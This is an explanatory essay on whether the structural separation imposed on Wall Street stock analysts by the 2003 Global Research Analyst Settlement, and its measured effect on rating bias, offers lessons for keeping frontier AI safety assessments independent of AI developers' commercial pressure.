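# Can structural separation keep frontier AI safety assessments independent of commercial pressure?

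## Stock analysts, AI safety assessors and the pressures on their judgement

In April 2003, US regulators and ten large investment banks agreed to the Global Research Analyst Settlement. Regulators had accused the banks of letting their deal-makers pressure their stock analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. The ten banks agreed to pay roughly $1.4 billion and to follow a set of rules, called the undertakings, that kept deal-makers and analysts apart. Two more banks settled on much the same terms in 2004. The rules lasted, in changing form, until December 2025.

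Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face a comparable problem. They, or outside organisations, judge whether a new model could cause severe harm, and the same companies make their money by selling the model. The banks accepted a form of structural separation, which removes a business unit's power over an assessor's orders, budget, pay or contacts. Whether separation could keep AI safety assessments independent of commercial pressure depends partly on how well it worked for analysts and partly on how similar the two cases are.

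### Why banks wanted favourable ratings

A stock analyst studies publicly traded companies, usually within one industry, and estimates their future earnings, cash flow and chances of survival. The analyst publishes reports, each with a rating such as "buy", "hold" or "sell". Analysts at investment banks write for the bank's customers, but by the 1990s their ratings also reached the general public through television and the internet.

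The bank also earns fees from companies for underwriting their share offerings (organising the sale of the shares to investors) and advising on mergers. Shorter (2003) explained how these fees became so important in *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity*, a report for the US Congress. The New York Stock Exchange required its members to charge fixed commissions on trades until the mid-1970s. After it dropped that requirement, competition cut commissions, and many firms shifted towards the more profitable deal work in the 1990s, when large numbers of technology companies were going public. By 2000, investment banking accounted for about 68% of the $28 billion that the top five brokerage firms earned. Most underwriters reportedly charged about 7.5% of a deal's size, so a $200 million offering would bring in about $15 million.

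Research could help win that business. Executives of a newly listed company typically had to wait six months before selling their own shares, and they cared a good deal about what the price would be then. An analyst who praised the stock could help keep the price up.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, examined nine brokerage firms to see how close their analysts and bankers had become. Its acting chair told Congress in *Conflicts of Interest Faced by Brokerage Firms and Their Research Analysts* (Unger, 2001) that in 308 of the 317 first-time share offerings examined, the firm that underwrote the shares also published research on them. Bankers had a say in analysts' bonuses at seven of the nine firms, and at one firm the head of investment banking set the bonus pool for the whole research department.

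### Henry Blodget and GoTo.com

In their joint announcement of the settlement with ten investment banks, regulators alleged that from about mid-1999 to mid-2001 or later, bankers at all ten had improper influence over analysts, and that three of the banks had published fraudulent research (SEC, *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions*, 2003). The banks neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

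One of the three was Merrill Lynch, where Henry Blodget ran internet research. Merrill rated stocks from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), but Blodget gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5 from 1999 to 2001. A junior colleague told a client that "we don't cover anything below a 3".

In September 2000 Merrill won the job of arranging a private share sale for the European subsidiary of GoTo.com, an internet advertising company, and Blodget's team prepared its first report on GoTo in connection with the deal. According to the SEC's complaint against Blodget, a junior analyst saw no reason to own the stock and objected to a 2-2 rating, saying that small investors were losing their retirement savings so that GoTo's finance chief would not be angry. A banker wrote that he thought the plan was to start at 3-1 (neutral for the year, buy beyond it) as soon as the share price hit $10. Blodget published a 3-1 rating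 on 11 January 2001, after the price had passed $10. When a client asked him that day what was so interesting about GoTo except banking fees, he replied "nothin".

In May, two days after Merrill had recommended GoTo's stock in print, GoTo told Merrill that it was leaning towards another bank for its next share offering. Within hours a colleague sent Blodget a draft downgrade, and he responded with an obscenity about GoTo. Merrill published the downgrade on 6 June, the morning GoTo named its underwriters and left Merrill out.

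Merrill also asked its analysts to list what they had done for investment banking. In November 2000 Blodget listed more than 52 completed or possible deals and put the revenue from his group's banking work over the preceding year at about $115 million. CNN (2002) reported that his salary rose from $3 million to $12 million shortly after he answered such a survey. The timing doesn't show how much of the raise was a reward for deals, since Blodget was also the top-ranked analyst in his field, but the SEC alleged that banking revenue counted in setting analysts' pay. According to the SEC (2003), regulators permanently barred him from the securities industry in April 2003 and required him to pay $4 million. He neither admitted nor denied the charges.

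### What an AI safety assessment is

A frontier AI model is one at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" for any general-purpose system at most a year behind the best current performance. The abilities that make such a model worth paying for can also help someone break into computer networks or build a weapon. A safety assessment is a judgement, based on tests and other evidence, of whether a model or its developer's safeguards pose a risk of severe harm.

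The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a two-stage process. Assessors first test the model's capabilities, such as whether it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and compare the results with a threshold in the developer's own safety policy. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, and assessors then examine how well these work, for instance by trying to bypass them. The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. If it isn't, the company must strengthen the safeguards, offer the model to fewer customers or with fewer functions, or wait, all of which cost money. An unwelcome finding can therefore hurt a product launch, much as a "sell" rating could hurt a share offering.

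The developer's own staff carry out both stages. Outside organisations may add to their work by repeating the company's tests, applying their own methods, or supplying expertise the company lacks, for example in classified fields. The Forum's members decide when to involve these organisations and how deeply. The term "safety assessor" covers both staff and outside evaluators.

### Conflict of interest and bias

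An assessor has a conflict of interest when the assessor or their employer stands to gain from one answer rather than another. The assessor's answers are biased if they lean the same way over many cases. *Securities Research* (2012), a study of analyst conflicts by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, stresses that a conflict does not necessarily mean that the research is biased.

Blodget was right about GoTo despite a conflict of interest. On 25 April 2001, after GoTo reported strong quarterly results, he raised its rating to 2-1 and forecast that its shares, then at $11.57, would reach $18 to $19. Nine days later they closed at $21.92. Merrill, his employer, wanted GoTo's business throughout and pitched for its next share offering in mid-May.

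Analysts with no conflict of interest can also be badly wrong. Enron, an energy-trading company that had kept a great deal of debt off its books, went bankrupt in December 2001. Shorter cites an informal *Forbes* survey of eight investment newsletters with no brokerage ties. Most had told subscribers to sell Enron by May 2001, well ahead of the banks' analysts, but one kept recommending the stock through November. A single good or bad call is therefore weak evidence about bias, and to measure it, researchers have to compare many ratings from conflicted and unconflicted analysts.

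### Disclosure and separation

Structural separation changes the assessor's position, whereas disclosure only tells the reader that a conflict exists. Merrill accepted some of each, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003). It had to disclose on the first page of every research report whether it did or sought banking business with the company, and its bankers could no longer evaluate analysts. Neither measure removes the conflict, because the bank as a whole still profits when a client likes its rating. Separation only blocks the routes by which that interest can influence the analyst.

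US securities regulation had traditionally relied on disclosure, but in 2001 the SEC's examiners found firms' disclosures patchy. Some firms wrote only that they or their employees "may" hold shares in a company they recommended. Roni Michaely, a professor at Cornell's business school, argued that since analyst bias was not illegal, it was probably better to educate investors about it. But Representative John LaFalce wanted conflicts "minimized or eliminated, not simply disclosed", as quoted in American Banker's *SEC: Analyst Conflicts Eroding Trust*.

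*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that AI evaluators with financial conflicts disclose them and recuse themselves, meaning they step aside from the assessment. It treats political and ideological conflicts as harder to detect and contain. Recusal may suit an outside organisation with several evaluators to choose from, but it does little for a company's own test team, because all its members work for that company.

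### Five channels of pressure

Commercial pressure can reach an assessor in at least five ways: through orders, money, contact, the choice of assessor, and access to what is being assessed.

The plainest of these pressures is a direct order. Jack Grubman, Wall Street's leading telecommunications analyst, worked for Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup. In April 2001, after one company he covered went bankrupt, he wrote to colleagues that six others "must not remain buys". The SEC's complaint against Grubman alleges that the head of investment banking then told him not to downgrade them, because that would anger the companies and hurt the bank's business. Grubman downgraded the first of the six in June and the last two in November. SEC examiners visited nine firms in 2001, and none had reported that its bankers had authority to stop a downgrade, so a formal reporting line is a poor guide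 to who can give orders. The AI example has to be hypothetical. An executive who wants a model on sale by a certain date might tell the company's test team to describe the remaining risk as acceptable.

Pay can influence judgement without anyone giving explicit instructions. Salomon's bankers scored its analysts each year, and for 2000 they gave Grubman the top mark and ranked him first. The bank's retail brokers, whose customers had bought the stocks he recommended, ranked him last. He received more than $20 million that year. In AI, the clearest example is the company-pays model, in which a developer pays the outside evaluator that judges its system. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying evaluators.

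Contact is harder to judge because some of it is useful. In November 2000, a senior Merrill analyst circulated a draft note that downgraded three wireless and internet companies, including Aether. According to the SEC's complaint against Merrill, research managers set up a call with the bankers responsible for Aether, who argued against the change, as Aether's management then did in a meeting. Merrill downgraded the other two companies and left Aether at its highest rating. Nobody in this account gave an order, and arguments from people who know a company well may be sound. AI assessment depends on similar conversations. The Frontier Model Forum considers reviews of a developer's safety reasoning most effective when reviewers and developers go back and forth over the points in doubt. These exchanges also give the developer repeated chances to argue for a milder finding. Brundage and colleagues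 would let companies correct factual errors through a structured procedure that guards against undue influence.

A company that dislikes its assessor may try to get a different one. In *The Role of the Financial Institutions in Enron's Collapse*, Senator Carl Levin (2002) described an April 1998 Merrill memorandum saying that Enron had shut the bank out of a large share offering solely because it thought Merrill's analyst, John Olson, was not supportive enough. Senator Susan Collins (2002) told the same hearing that Merrill later got a place in the offering. Within months Olson had left, and his successor raised Enron from neutral to buy. Senate investigators said that Merrill had ousted Olson; a Merrill official disputed that account, as Investment Executive's *U.S. Senator Says Merrill Lynch Helped Enron Cook Books* reported. An AI developer that hires its own evaluators can likewise hire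 different ones next time. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for favourable auditors.

Assessors need access that only the company they are assessing can give. Unger warned in 2001 that companies might threaten to cut an analyst off from their management after a negative report, and she thought this pressure was harder for a bank to deal with because it came from outside. AI evaluators are more dependent on the company because they need the model itself, whereas a stock analyst who had been cut off could still read the company's published accounts. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe a model risk losing access, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

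An employer can change orders, pay and internal contact. A company under assessment largely decides which outside assessor to use and what access to give them. It therefore matters which of these five channels the settlement closed, whether analysts' bias fell afterwards, and which channels remain open between AI companies and the people who assess their models.

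## What the 2003 settlement required banks to separate

The undertakings were in Addendum A, which was part of a federal court's judgment against each bank. Judge William Pauley approved the first ten banks' judgments on 31 October 2003, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*. In September 2004 the court amended the text and entered judgments against the last two banks, Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners. To change an undertaking, a bank needed the agreement of both the SEC and the court.

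The amended text, the SEC's *Addendum A*, defines two groups of bank staff. "Investment Banking" means everyone whose main work is winning and carrying out deals, plus their supervisors up to the heads of that department. "Research" means everyone whose main work is writing or publishing reports on stocks, plus their supervisors. A chief executive belongs to neither group, which leads to several of the limits described below. The undertakings covered only stocks and securities convertible into stocks, so they excluded analysts who rate bonds, though the GAO found that those analysts face similar conflicts.

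### Orders and coverage

The settlement required banks to keep the reporting lines for research and banking entirely separate, so that no analyst reported to a banker, directly or indirectly. This alone would have changed little, because bankers had been able to pressure analysts without formal authority over them. The banks therefore also had to instruct their staff to tell legal or compliance staff immediately about any attempt to influence a research report for the sake of banking business.

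The settlement separated research from investment banking only up to the heads of the two departments. Both could report to the same executive, provided that this executive had no direct responsibility for investment banking. That executive still answered for the profits of both departments.

Each bank also had to set up an oversight committee of research managers, which could include others but not bankers. The committee reviewed every change of rating, beforehand where practicable, and every material change in a price target (the analyst's forecast of the share price). It also had to review existing reports from time to time to consider whether any rating should change. These periodic reviews matter because pressure often keeps a rating from changing. A committee that reviewed only changes would have had nothing to examine while Grubman left his "buy" ratings in place.

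The settlement barred bankers from any input into decisions to start or stop covering a particular company, and research managers could not consider actual or hoped-for banking fees in those decisions. When analysts dropped a company, they had to publish a final report giving the reason, which made it harder to abandon a stock quietly instead of downgrading it.

The coverage rule had a large exception for decisions about whole categories of company, and its listed examples included all companies whose shares the bank underwrites. A bank could therefore have a standing policy of covering all its underwriting clients. In *Global Research Settlement* (2004), a letter to the banks' lawyer, SEC staff added that the managers of the two departments could discuss categories without a chaperone and mention individual companies when necessary. Under such a policy, a client could still count on getting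 a report, but the bankers could not decide its rating.

### Budgets and pay

Senior management had to set the research budget without input from bankers and without regard to specific banking revenue. Once a year, the audit committee of the parent company's board, or a comparable independent group, had to check that management had done so.

The settlement required research managers and senior management to set analysts' pay using criteria written in advance, and to document the reasons for each decision. Bankers could not evaluate analysts or comment on their pay, and no analyst's pay could depend, directly or indirectly, on banking revenue. The board's compensation committee reviewed the process every year.

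The settlement required banks to base a "significant portion" of a lead analyst's pay on the quality and accuracy of the analyst's research. To judge quality, a bank could use the opinions of investing customers, its own sales staff and independent surveys. To judge accuracy, it could compare the analyst's ratings, price targets and forecasts with how the companies and their shares performed, and rank the analyst against those at other firms. Under these rules, Salomon's retail brokers could still have marked Grubman down, but its bankers would have had no say in his evaluation. However, the undertakings set no percentage for "significant", and managers could also consider seniority, productivity and what rival employers were offering.

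The main limit on both rules is that budgets and pay could reflect the revenue of the whole firm. Investment banking brought in about 68% of the top five brokerage firms' revenue in 2000. If a bank with that share had set its research bonuses as a fixed percentage of total revenue, a 10% rise in investment banking revenue would have raised them by nearly 7%.

An analyst's bonus would have depended much less on any single deal. The five firms earned an average of $5.6 billion each, so winning a $200 million share offering, with its fee of about $15 million, would have raised the bonus pool by less than 0.3%. Under the exception, analysts therefore still benefited when the bank won more deals, but they had little to gain from flattering one particular client. This was an improvement on Merrill's practice of asking analysts to list the deals they had helped with.

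State regulators, institutional investors and academics told the GAO that analysts still had a conflict of interest, because they knew a negative rating could hurt the banking business and, through it, their own pay. The settlement let firms keep doing both research and investment banking. Officials from a consumer group said that forbidding this would eliminate the conflict.

### The firewall

Contact between analysts and bankers was the hardest thing to regulate, since banks had some good reasons to allow it. The undertakings banned all communication between the two departments except in listed cases.

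Several supporting rules made the ban easier to enforce. Research and investment banking had to sit apart, an arrangement designed to prevent both deliberate and accidental leaks of information. Two of the monitors who later inspected the banks recognised the limits of this measure, but the GAO read their reports as suggesting that the distance reminded people they were not supposed to talk. Research also had to have its own legal and compliance staff, so that the people advising analysts did not work mainly for the bankers. These lawyers could belong to the bank's general legal department. In the version that the State of Maine published for Thomas Weisel, they could also do other work unrelated to investment banking.

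Analysts could no longer help to win deals. They could not attend pitches, where a bank asks a company for its business, or talk to a company to solicit business. SEC staff interpreted this ban to mean that a bank could not even print its analyst's name, biography or industry ranking in its pitch materials. Analysts also had to stay out of road shows, where a company and its bankers present a share offering to investors. These bans protected analysts from pressure to write favorable reports, since a company that had met an enthusiastic analyst at a pitch would expect an enthusiastic report afterwards.

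The exceptions let the bank go on using what its analysts knew:

- Bankers could ask for analysts' views on a proposed deal, a possible client or trends in an industry, but only through research managers or with a chaperone present.
- Analysts could advise the bank's commitment committee, which decides whether the bank should take part in a deal. The bankers on the deal could attend, but the analysts also had to have a chance to speak without them.
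- Analysts could help to check that a company's offering documents disclosed enough, and could pass their findings to bankers in front of a lawyer or compliance officer.
- Once the bank had won a deal, analysts could discuss its price and structure with the equity capital markets group, the part of the banking department that specialises in pricing offerings. They could also brief the bank's sales staff and investors.
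- Analysts and bankers could attend the same large conferences and company meetings, and could talk freely about anything unrelated to their work.

The exception for the equity capital markets group is wider than it looks, because it let analysts discuss a live deal with some bankers without a chaperone. Its main safeguard was that the bank had already won the business, so the analyst's opinion could no longer help with that, although a sceptical opinion could still make the shares harder to sell.

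SEC staff had to rule on small details of the firewall. Bankers could listen silently, from another location, to analysts' morning briefing calls with the sales force, but not to analysts' calls with investors. Analysts and bankers could both join a golf outing open to large numbers of conference guests, but they could not play in the same group as a client or arrange the foursomes to put particular clients with bankers or analysts.

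### A banker asks about a possible client

Suppose that in 2005 a banker is considering whether to offer to arrange a share sale for a software company that one of the bank's analysts covers. The banker wants to know whether the analyst thinks the company is sound.

The banker may not call the analyst alone, even to arrange a time to talk. An assistant on either side can handle the scheduling, as long as nobody exchanges any other information. The banker can send the question through research management, but the SEC staff expected the managers who pass on such questions not to cover the company or edit reports on it. Alternatively, the banker can speak to the analyst directly with a chaperone on the call. The chaperone may come from research's own legal staff or from elsewhere in the bank's legal and compliance departments, with suitable training, but may not be a lawyer who mainly supports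 the bankers.

The banker may ask what the analyst thinks of this company as a candidate for a share sale. The banker may not ask which software companies might want to raise money this year, because analysts may not pick out deals for bankers. The banker also may not call to learn more about the company when no deal is in view. If the analyst replies that the company's growth is slowing, and later becomes more worried, the analyst can send further warnings without being asked again, but these must also go through a manager or be chaperoned. The bank may pay analysts for vetting deals in this way, though the SEC's staff did not expect the number of favourable opinions to affect anyone's pay.

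If a banker decides to pitch to a company, the bank's analyst may not take part. If the company asks to meet the analyst, the banker can tell it to call the research department but cannot warn the analyst to expect the call. The analyst may then meet the company and answer its questions, even about valuation, if no banker is present and the purpose is not to solicit business.

The undertakings did not require a record of what the banker and the analyst said to each other. They required written logs only for spoken briefings to ten or more salespeople or investors about a deal the bank had already won. The original 2003 text, which survives in the State of Maine's *Addendum A* for Bear Stearns, required no logs. A bank could choose to keep notes, and the industry-wide rules required a record if the conversation turned to the content of a research report. Otherwise, an inspector later checking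 whether the banker had pressured the analyst would have had to ask the people on the call, all of whom worked for the bank.

### What the undertakings left to outsiders

Starting with the first quarter of 2005, each bank had to publish its analysts' record online within 90 days of the end of each quarter. The record had to include the ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts from the bank's reports, with the name of the analyst and the date. Outsiders could use it to check whether an analyst had been right and to compare banks, though publishing it did not take away anyone's power over the analysts. The first page of every report also had to warn readers that the bank did or sought to do business with the companies it covered.

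None of these rules bound the companies that analysts wrote about. A company could still give its deals to the bank whose analyst it liked best, or refuse to speak to an analyst who had criticised it. NASD and the NYSE (2005), which then wrote rules for US brokers, considered companies' retaliation against analysts in their joint report on the industry-wide rules. The NYSE thought such retaliation depended too much on the facts of each case, and was too hard to prove, for a listing rule to work, so it endorsed voluntary guidelines instead. Of the five channels of pressure, the undertakings dealt with orders, money and contact inside the bank, but barely touched access or the choice of assessor.

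### The independent monitor

Each bank had to hire an independent monitor, at its own expense, to check that it met these requirements. This resembles the company-pays arrangement in AI, except that the bank gave up most of the power a paying client usually has.

The monitor had to be acceptable to the staff of the SEC, the NYSE, NASD, the president of the state securities regulators' association, and the New York attorney general's office. The bank had to pay the monitor's "reasonable and customary rates" and could not dismiss the monitor without written approval from SEC staff. During the work and for three years afterwards, the monitor could not take a job or any consulting, legal, auditing or other professional work from the bank or its affiliates. The same ban applied to the monitor's firm and assistants unless SEC staff consented in writing. These terms limited the bank's ability to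 influence the monitor through the threat of dismissal or the prospect of future work.

The monitor's review was to start 18 months after the judgment, on 30 April 2005, and the report was due by the end of October. The bank had to make its employees available and hand over the documents the monitor reasonably requested, except legally privileged ones. It could comment on a draft before the report went to the regulators. It then had to adopt every recommendation unless it showed that one was unreasonable, impractical or not worth the cost, or proposed another way to reach the same goal. If the bank and the monitor still disagreed, SEC staff decided.

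The monitors read the banks' policies, inspected the offices and interviewed managers and staff. They had filed their reports by February 2006. According to the GAO, they all concluded that their bank had put effective policies in place, and they all recommended improvements, mostly to clarify procedures or make compliance easier to track. Every bank had certified its own compliance by August 2008.

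These findings are good evidence that the banks made the changes they had promised, but weaker evidence about bias, because the monitors examined procedures and were not asked to test whether the ratings favoured banking clients. Each bank had only one such review, about two years in and on a date it knew beforehand. The reports went to the bank and the regulators and were protected from public disclosure, so investors could not read them.

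### The payments and the expiry clause

The first ten banks paid $1,387.5 million. Of this, $487.5 million was penalties and $387.5 million was disgorgement, or handing back gains from the alleged misconduct. Another $432.5 million paid for independent firms' research, which the banks had to offer their customers for five years, and $80 million went to investor education. Salomon paid the most, $400 million, and Piper Jaffray the least, $32.5 million. The penalties included $100 million that Merrill had paid in an earlier settlement with the states. *Research Analyst Regulation* (Gude, 2012), a set of slides by an SEC lawyer, gives $460 million for independent research, which probably includes the two banks that settled in 2004.

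Judge Pauley found a conflict of interest in the settlement's own payment arrangements because an affiliate of one of the banks earned fees for managing the court's accounts. The money for customers and investor education went to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York instead.

The regulators expected general rules to replace the undertakings eventually. If the SEC adopted or approved a rule expressly meant to replace an undertaking, the rule would apply instead. The parties also expected the SEC to agree to changes to any separation or disclosure undertaking still in force after about five years, unless it thought the changes were against the public interest.

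NASD and the NYSE never replaced the settlement's terms in the way the clause described. They wrote many similar rules but did not declare that any of them superseded the settlement. Officials at FINRA, which took over their regulatory work in 2007, told the GAO that the settlement's stricter terms responded to alleged misconduct at particular firms, and that extending them would burden firms that had done nothing wrong, especially small ones. The settlement therefore remained in force alongside the new rules. The court dropped some of its undertakings in 2010, and the rest ended in 2025.

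### The rules for every other firm

The industry-wide rules began before the settlement. The SEC approved a first round in May 2002, which stopped bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports and banned paying analysts for specific deals. A second round in July 2003 banned analysts from pitching, required a pay committee without bankers, and implemented requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A third round in April 2005 barred analysts from road shows.

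According to NASD and the NYSE, the basic difference in design was that the settlement prohibited all contact between analysts and bankers except what it expressly allowed, while the industry-wide rules allowed any contact they did not expressly prohibit. The table sets out the main differences in the mid-2000s, drawing on their comparison and the GAO's.

| Subject | Undertakings (twelve banks) | Industry-wide rules (all brokers) |
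|---|---|---|
| Bankers' input into the research budget | Banned | No similar rule |
| Physical separation, separate legal staff, oversight committee | Required | No similar rule |
| Bankers reading draft reports | Banned | Allowed for checking facts, through legal or compliance staff |
| Pay that reflects the whole firm's profit | Allowed | Allowed, but the report must disclose it if the profit includes banking revenue |
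| Promising a company favourable research | No specific rule | Banned |
| Retaliating against an analyst for unfavourable research | No specific rule | Banned |
| Reports soon after a company's first share offering | No rule | None for 40 days from the lead banks, or 25 days from others in the sale |
| Analysts' trading in stocks they cover | No rule | Restricted |
| Outside monitor | Required once | No similar rule |

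The industry-wide rules required less structural separation than the settlement. They let bankers and analysts share an office and discuss possible clients without a witness. They also let bankers see reports before publication to check facts. In 2005, NASD and NYSE staff recommended ending this practice because other people could check the facts and a banker's review might invite pressure that would be hard to monitor.

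The industry-wide rules were stronger than the undertakings on timing and on what analysts did for their own benefit. A well-timed "buy" report could lift a newly listed company's share price just as its executives' six-month wait to sell ended. These rules barred the lead banks from publishing research on the company for 15 days before and after that date, except on significant news. The undertakings had no such ban, but it still applied to the twelve banks because they had to obey both sets of rules.

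About 220 firms did both research and investment banking in 2010, but only the twelve sanctioned banks had to follow the undertakings. Researchers could therefore compare the twelve with the rest to see what the stricter separation had added. However, SEC staff told the GAO that some other firms had adopted the settlement's terms voluntarily, which weakens the comparison. The first two rounds of industry-wide rules also took effect within about eighteen months of the court's approval of the settlement, so it is hard to tell whether the settlement or the rules changed analysts' behaviour.

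## Whether analysts' recommendations became less biased

Barber, Lehavy and colleagues found in *Buys, holds, and sells* (2006) that 74% of ratings from investment banks and brokers were buys and only 2% were sells at the height of the boom in internet shares. By the end of June 2003, 42% were buys and 17% were sells.

Most of this decline came too early for the settlement to have caused it. According to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004), which describes the same research, the share of buys started falling in mid-2000 and was down to 60% two years later. It then dropped to 45% in the second half of 2002, when an industry-wide rule began requiring every research report to show what percentage of the firm's ratings were buys, holds and sells. Only three points of the 32-point fall came in the first half of 2003,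 and the court did not approve the settlement until that October. The banks may have started to change in anticipation, since regulators had announced the outline of a deal in December 2002. Lehavy thought the weak economy and falling share prices probably explained part of the decline, and that the industry-wide rule had also played an important role.

Buy ratings can fall even if bias doesn't, because analysts with no conflict of interest would also have lowered many of their ratings as companies' prospects worsened. To measure bias, researchers need to know how an analyst without the conflict would have rated the same stock at the same time.

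### Measuring affiliation bias

Studies usually compare affiliated analysts with other analysts who cover the same company. Affiliated analysts work for firms that do investment banking business with the company they rate. Their extra optimism is called affiliation bias.

Suppose five analysts rate a software company from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy), and their ratings are 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2. The analyst who gave the 5 works for the bank that arranged the company's last share offering. Each analyst's relative rating is their rating minus the median, which here is 3. The affiliated analyst has a relative rating of +2, and the other four have relative ratings of +1, 0, 0 and −1, which average zero. The affiliated analyst is therefore two points more favourable than the average of the others.

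Suppose the market crashes and all five analysts lower their ratings by one point, to 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The number of buys falls from two to one. But the median also falls by a point, so the affiliated analyst's relative rating is still +2. Someone who counted buys would conclude that the bias had shrunk, although it hasn't changed.

Researchers average the gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts over thousands of ratings. They can then compare the gap before and after the settlement, and at sanctioned banks and other banks. The figures in this table are invented:

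| Gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, in rating points | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned banks | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Other banks | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

Here the bias falls by 80% at the sanctioned banks and by 20% at the others. Something that affected all banks equally, such as the crash or the industry-wide rules, could explain a fall of 0.10 in both rows. The remaining fall of 0.30 at the sanctioned banks needs an explanation that applies only to them.

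The measure has two weaknesses. First, a bank that is still trying to win a company's business has no deal with it yet, so its analyst counts as unaffiliated. If several such analysts are too optimistic, they raise the median and make the affiliated analyst look less biased. Second, a gap can exist without any pressure. A company may choose a bank because the bank's analyst already sincerely likes the company, and a firewall wouldn't close the resulting gap. But sincere enthusiasm alone wouldn't explain why the gap shrank at some banks and not at others.

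### Sanctioned banks and other banks

In *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (2017), Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller made this comparison with ratings from 1998 to 2009. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at analysts whose employers underwrote a company's shares. Corwin and his colleagues also counted analysts as affiliated if their employer had underwritten the company's debt or advised it on a merger.

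Before the settlement, affiliated analysts were too favourable at both groups of banks. Afterwards, the bias at the twelve sanctioned banks fell by as much as 81%, according to Larocque's summary, also titled *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*. At the other banks, affiliated analysts remained strongly biased, giving positive ratings more often and negative ratings less often than unaffiliated analysts. The three researchers concluded that the industry-wide rules were largely ineffective at large banks outside the settlement.

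This is the best evidence that the settlement achieved something the general rules did not. Corwin and his colleagues found a large difference even though some other firms had voluntarily adopted the settlement's terms, which should have made the difference harder to detect. However, regulators did not pick the twelve banks at random. The banks were mostly very large and had been through a public scandal, so they may have had reasons to change that other banks lacked.

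The bias at the twelve banks took years to disappear. Larocque reports that some remained just after the settlement and that it was gone by the end of the period. The remaining bias seems to have come from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. Newer analysts, who gradually replaced them, showed none. At the other banks, old and new analysts were both biased throughout.

Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, used a narrower definition of affiliation and a shorter period. According to the GAO, they compared ratings from November 2000 to August 2002 with ratings from September 2002 to December 2004. In the earlier period, analysts whose firms had recently underwritten a company's securities were more likely than others to rate it a buy. In the later period that difference largely disappeared, but affiliated analysts were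 still reluctant to give negative ratings. Wang and Kadan, in an earlier version of the same paper, concluded that the regulations had "partially achieved their goal". The remaining bias matters because a client may care more about avoiding a "sell" than about getting a "buy".

Kadan and his colleagues found that the bias in buy ratings faded among brokers in general, but Corwin and his colleagues found that it survived outside the twelve banks. The difference may be partly because the twelve were among the largest underwriters and so supplied many of the affiliated ratings in any industry-wide sample. Corwin and his colleagues also counted debt and merger business as affiliation, which Kadan's definition may have left out.

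Chen and Chen (2009), as described by the GAO, tested whether analysts were more favorable to companies that were raising a lot of outside money, and whether ratings rose with the amount of underwriting business at stake for the analyst's employer. In data from 1994 to 2005, both links existed before NASD Rule 2711, one of the first industry-wide rules, and remained afterwards but were weaker. Unlike the affiliation measure, this method can pick up an analyst's hope of future business as well as existing ties.

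Research on mergers compared the US with Britain and Australia, where the settlement had no direct force. Among analysts whose employers were advising a company on a merger, optimism relative to other analysts in the 180 days around the announcement fell significantly more in the US. The results for the 90 days before the announcement were mixed. Discussing this research in *The Integrity of Financial Analysts*, Lu, Hou and colleagues (2018) point out that bias is more likely to mislead investors in those 90 days, because they don't yet know that the analyst's firm may be working for the buyer.

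### Earnings forecasts

Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analyst Behavior*, compared about 1.6 million analysts' earnings forecasts with actual earnings for 7,315 companies in financial years 1996 to 2006. They subtracted actual earnings per share from the forecast and divided by the share price. A positive average means analysts were too optimistic.

The study divided the forecasts into three periods. The first ended in October 2000, when the SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure stopped companies from giving important information to favoured analysts before releasing it to the public. The second ended in December 2002 with the announcement of the settlement. The average forecast was too high by 1.72% of the share price in the first period, 1.97% in the second and 0.41% in the third. For a $50 share, that is 86 cents too high in the first period and about 21 cents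 in the third. The median error was close to zero for 2004, 2005 and 2006.

The forecasts improved by about the same amount at sanctioned and other firms. This need not conflict with what Corwin and his colleagues found, because Hovakimian and Saenyasiri measured the optimism of all analysts, whether or not their firms had business with the company. Even before the reforms, the average error at the twelve banks was smaller than elsewhere, though by only 0.04% of the share price. Earlier research cited in their paper also found no difference between the earnings forecasts of affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. A banking client's influence was apparently easier to see in ratings, perhaps because a published earnings figure soon exposes a bad forecast, while an analyst can defend a "buy" for years.

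Hovakimian and Saenyasiri suggest three reasons why forecasts improved everywhere. The industry-wide rules applied to all analysts, firms outside the settlement may have feared being investigated themselves, and analysts at smaller firms may have had less to gain from optimism once the big banks stopped rewarding it. They consider it impossible to separate the settlement's effect from that of the other rules introduced at about the same time.

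### Findings that point the other way

The GAO reviewed ten studies of the reforms for its 2012 report. Six covered how optimistic ratings were, and five of those showed fewer positive ratings, more negative ones, or both. Guan, Lu and Wong (2011), for instance, used data from 1998 to 2007 and found that analysts at the settlement banks became less favourable than other analysts about the same stocks. The GAO concluded that the settlement and the industry-wide rules were associated with better recommendations, but noted that other factors could have contributed.

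Only Leslie Boni (2005), who sorted the settlement banks' ratings into high, medium and low, found that they were more optimistic after the settlement. But the GAO points out that she did not control for differences between analysts or for other influences on their ratings. If "high" meant only a bank's top rating, a change of labels could also have affected her result, because many firms merged "strong buy" and "buy" into one category around this time.

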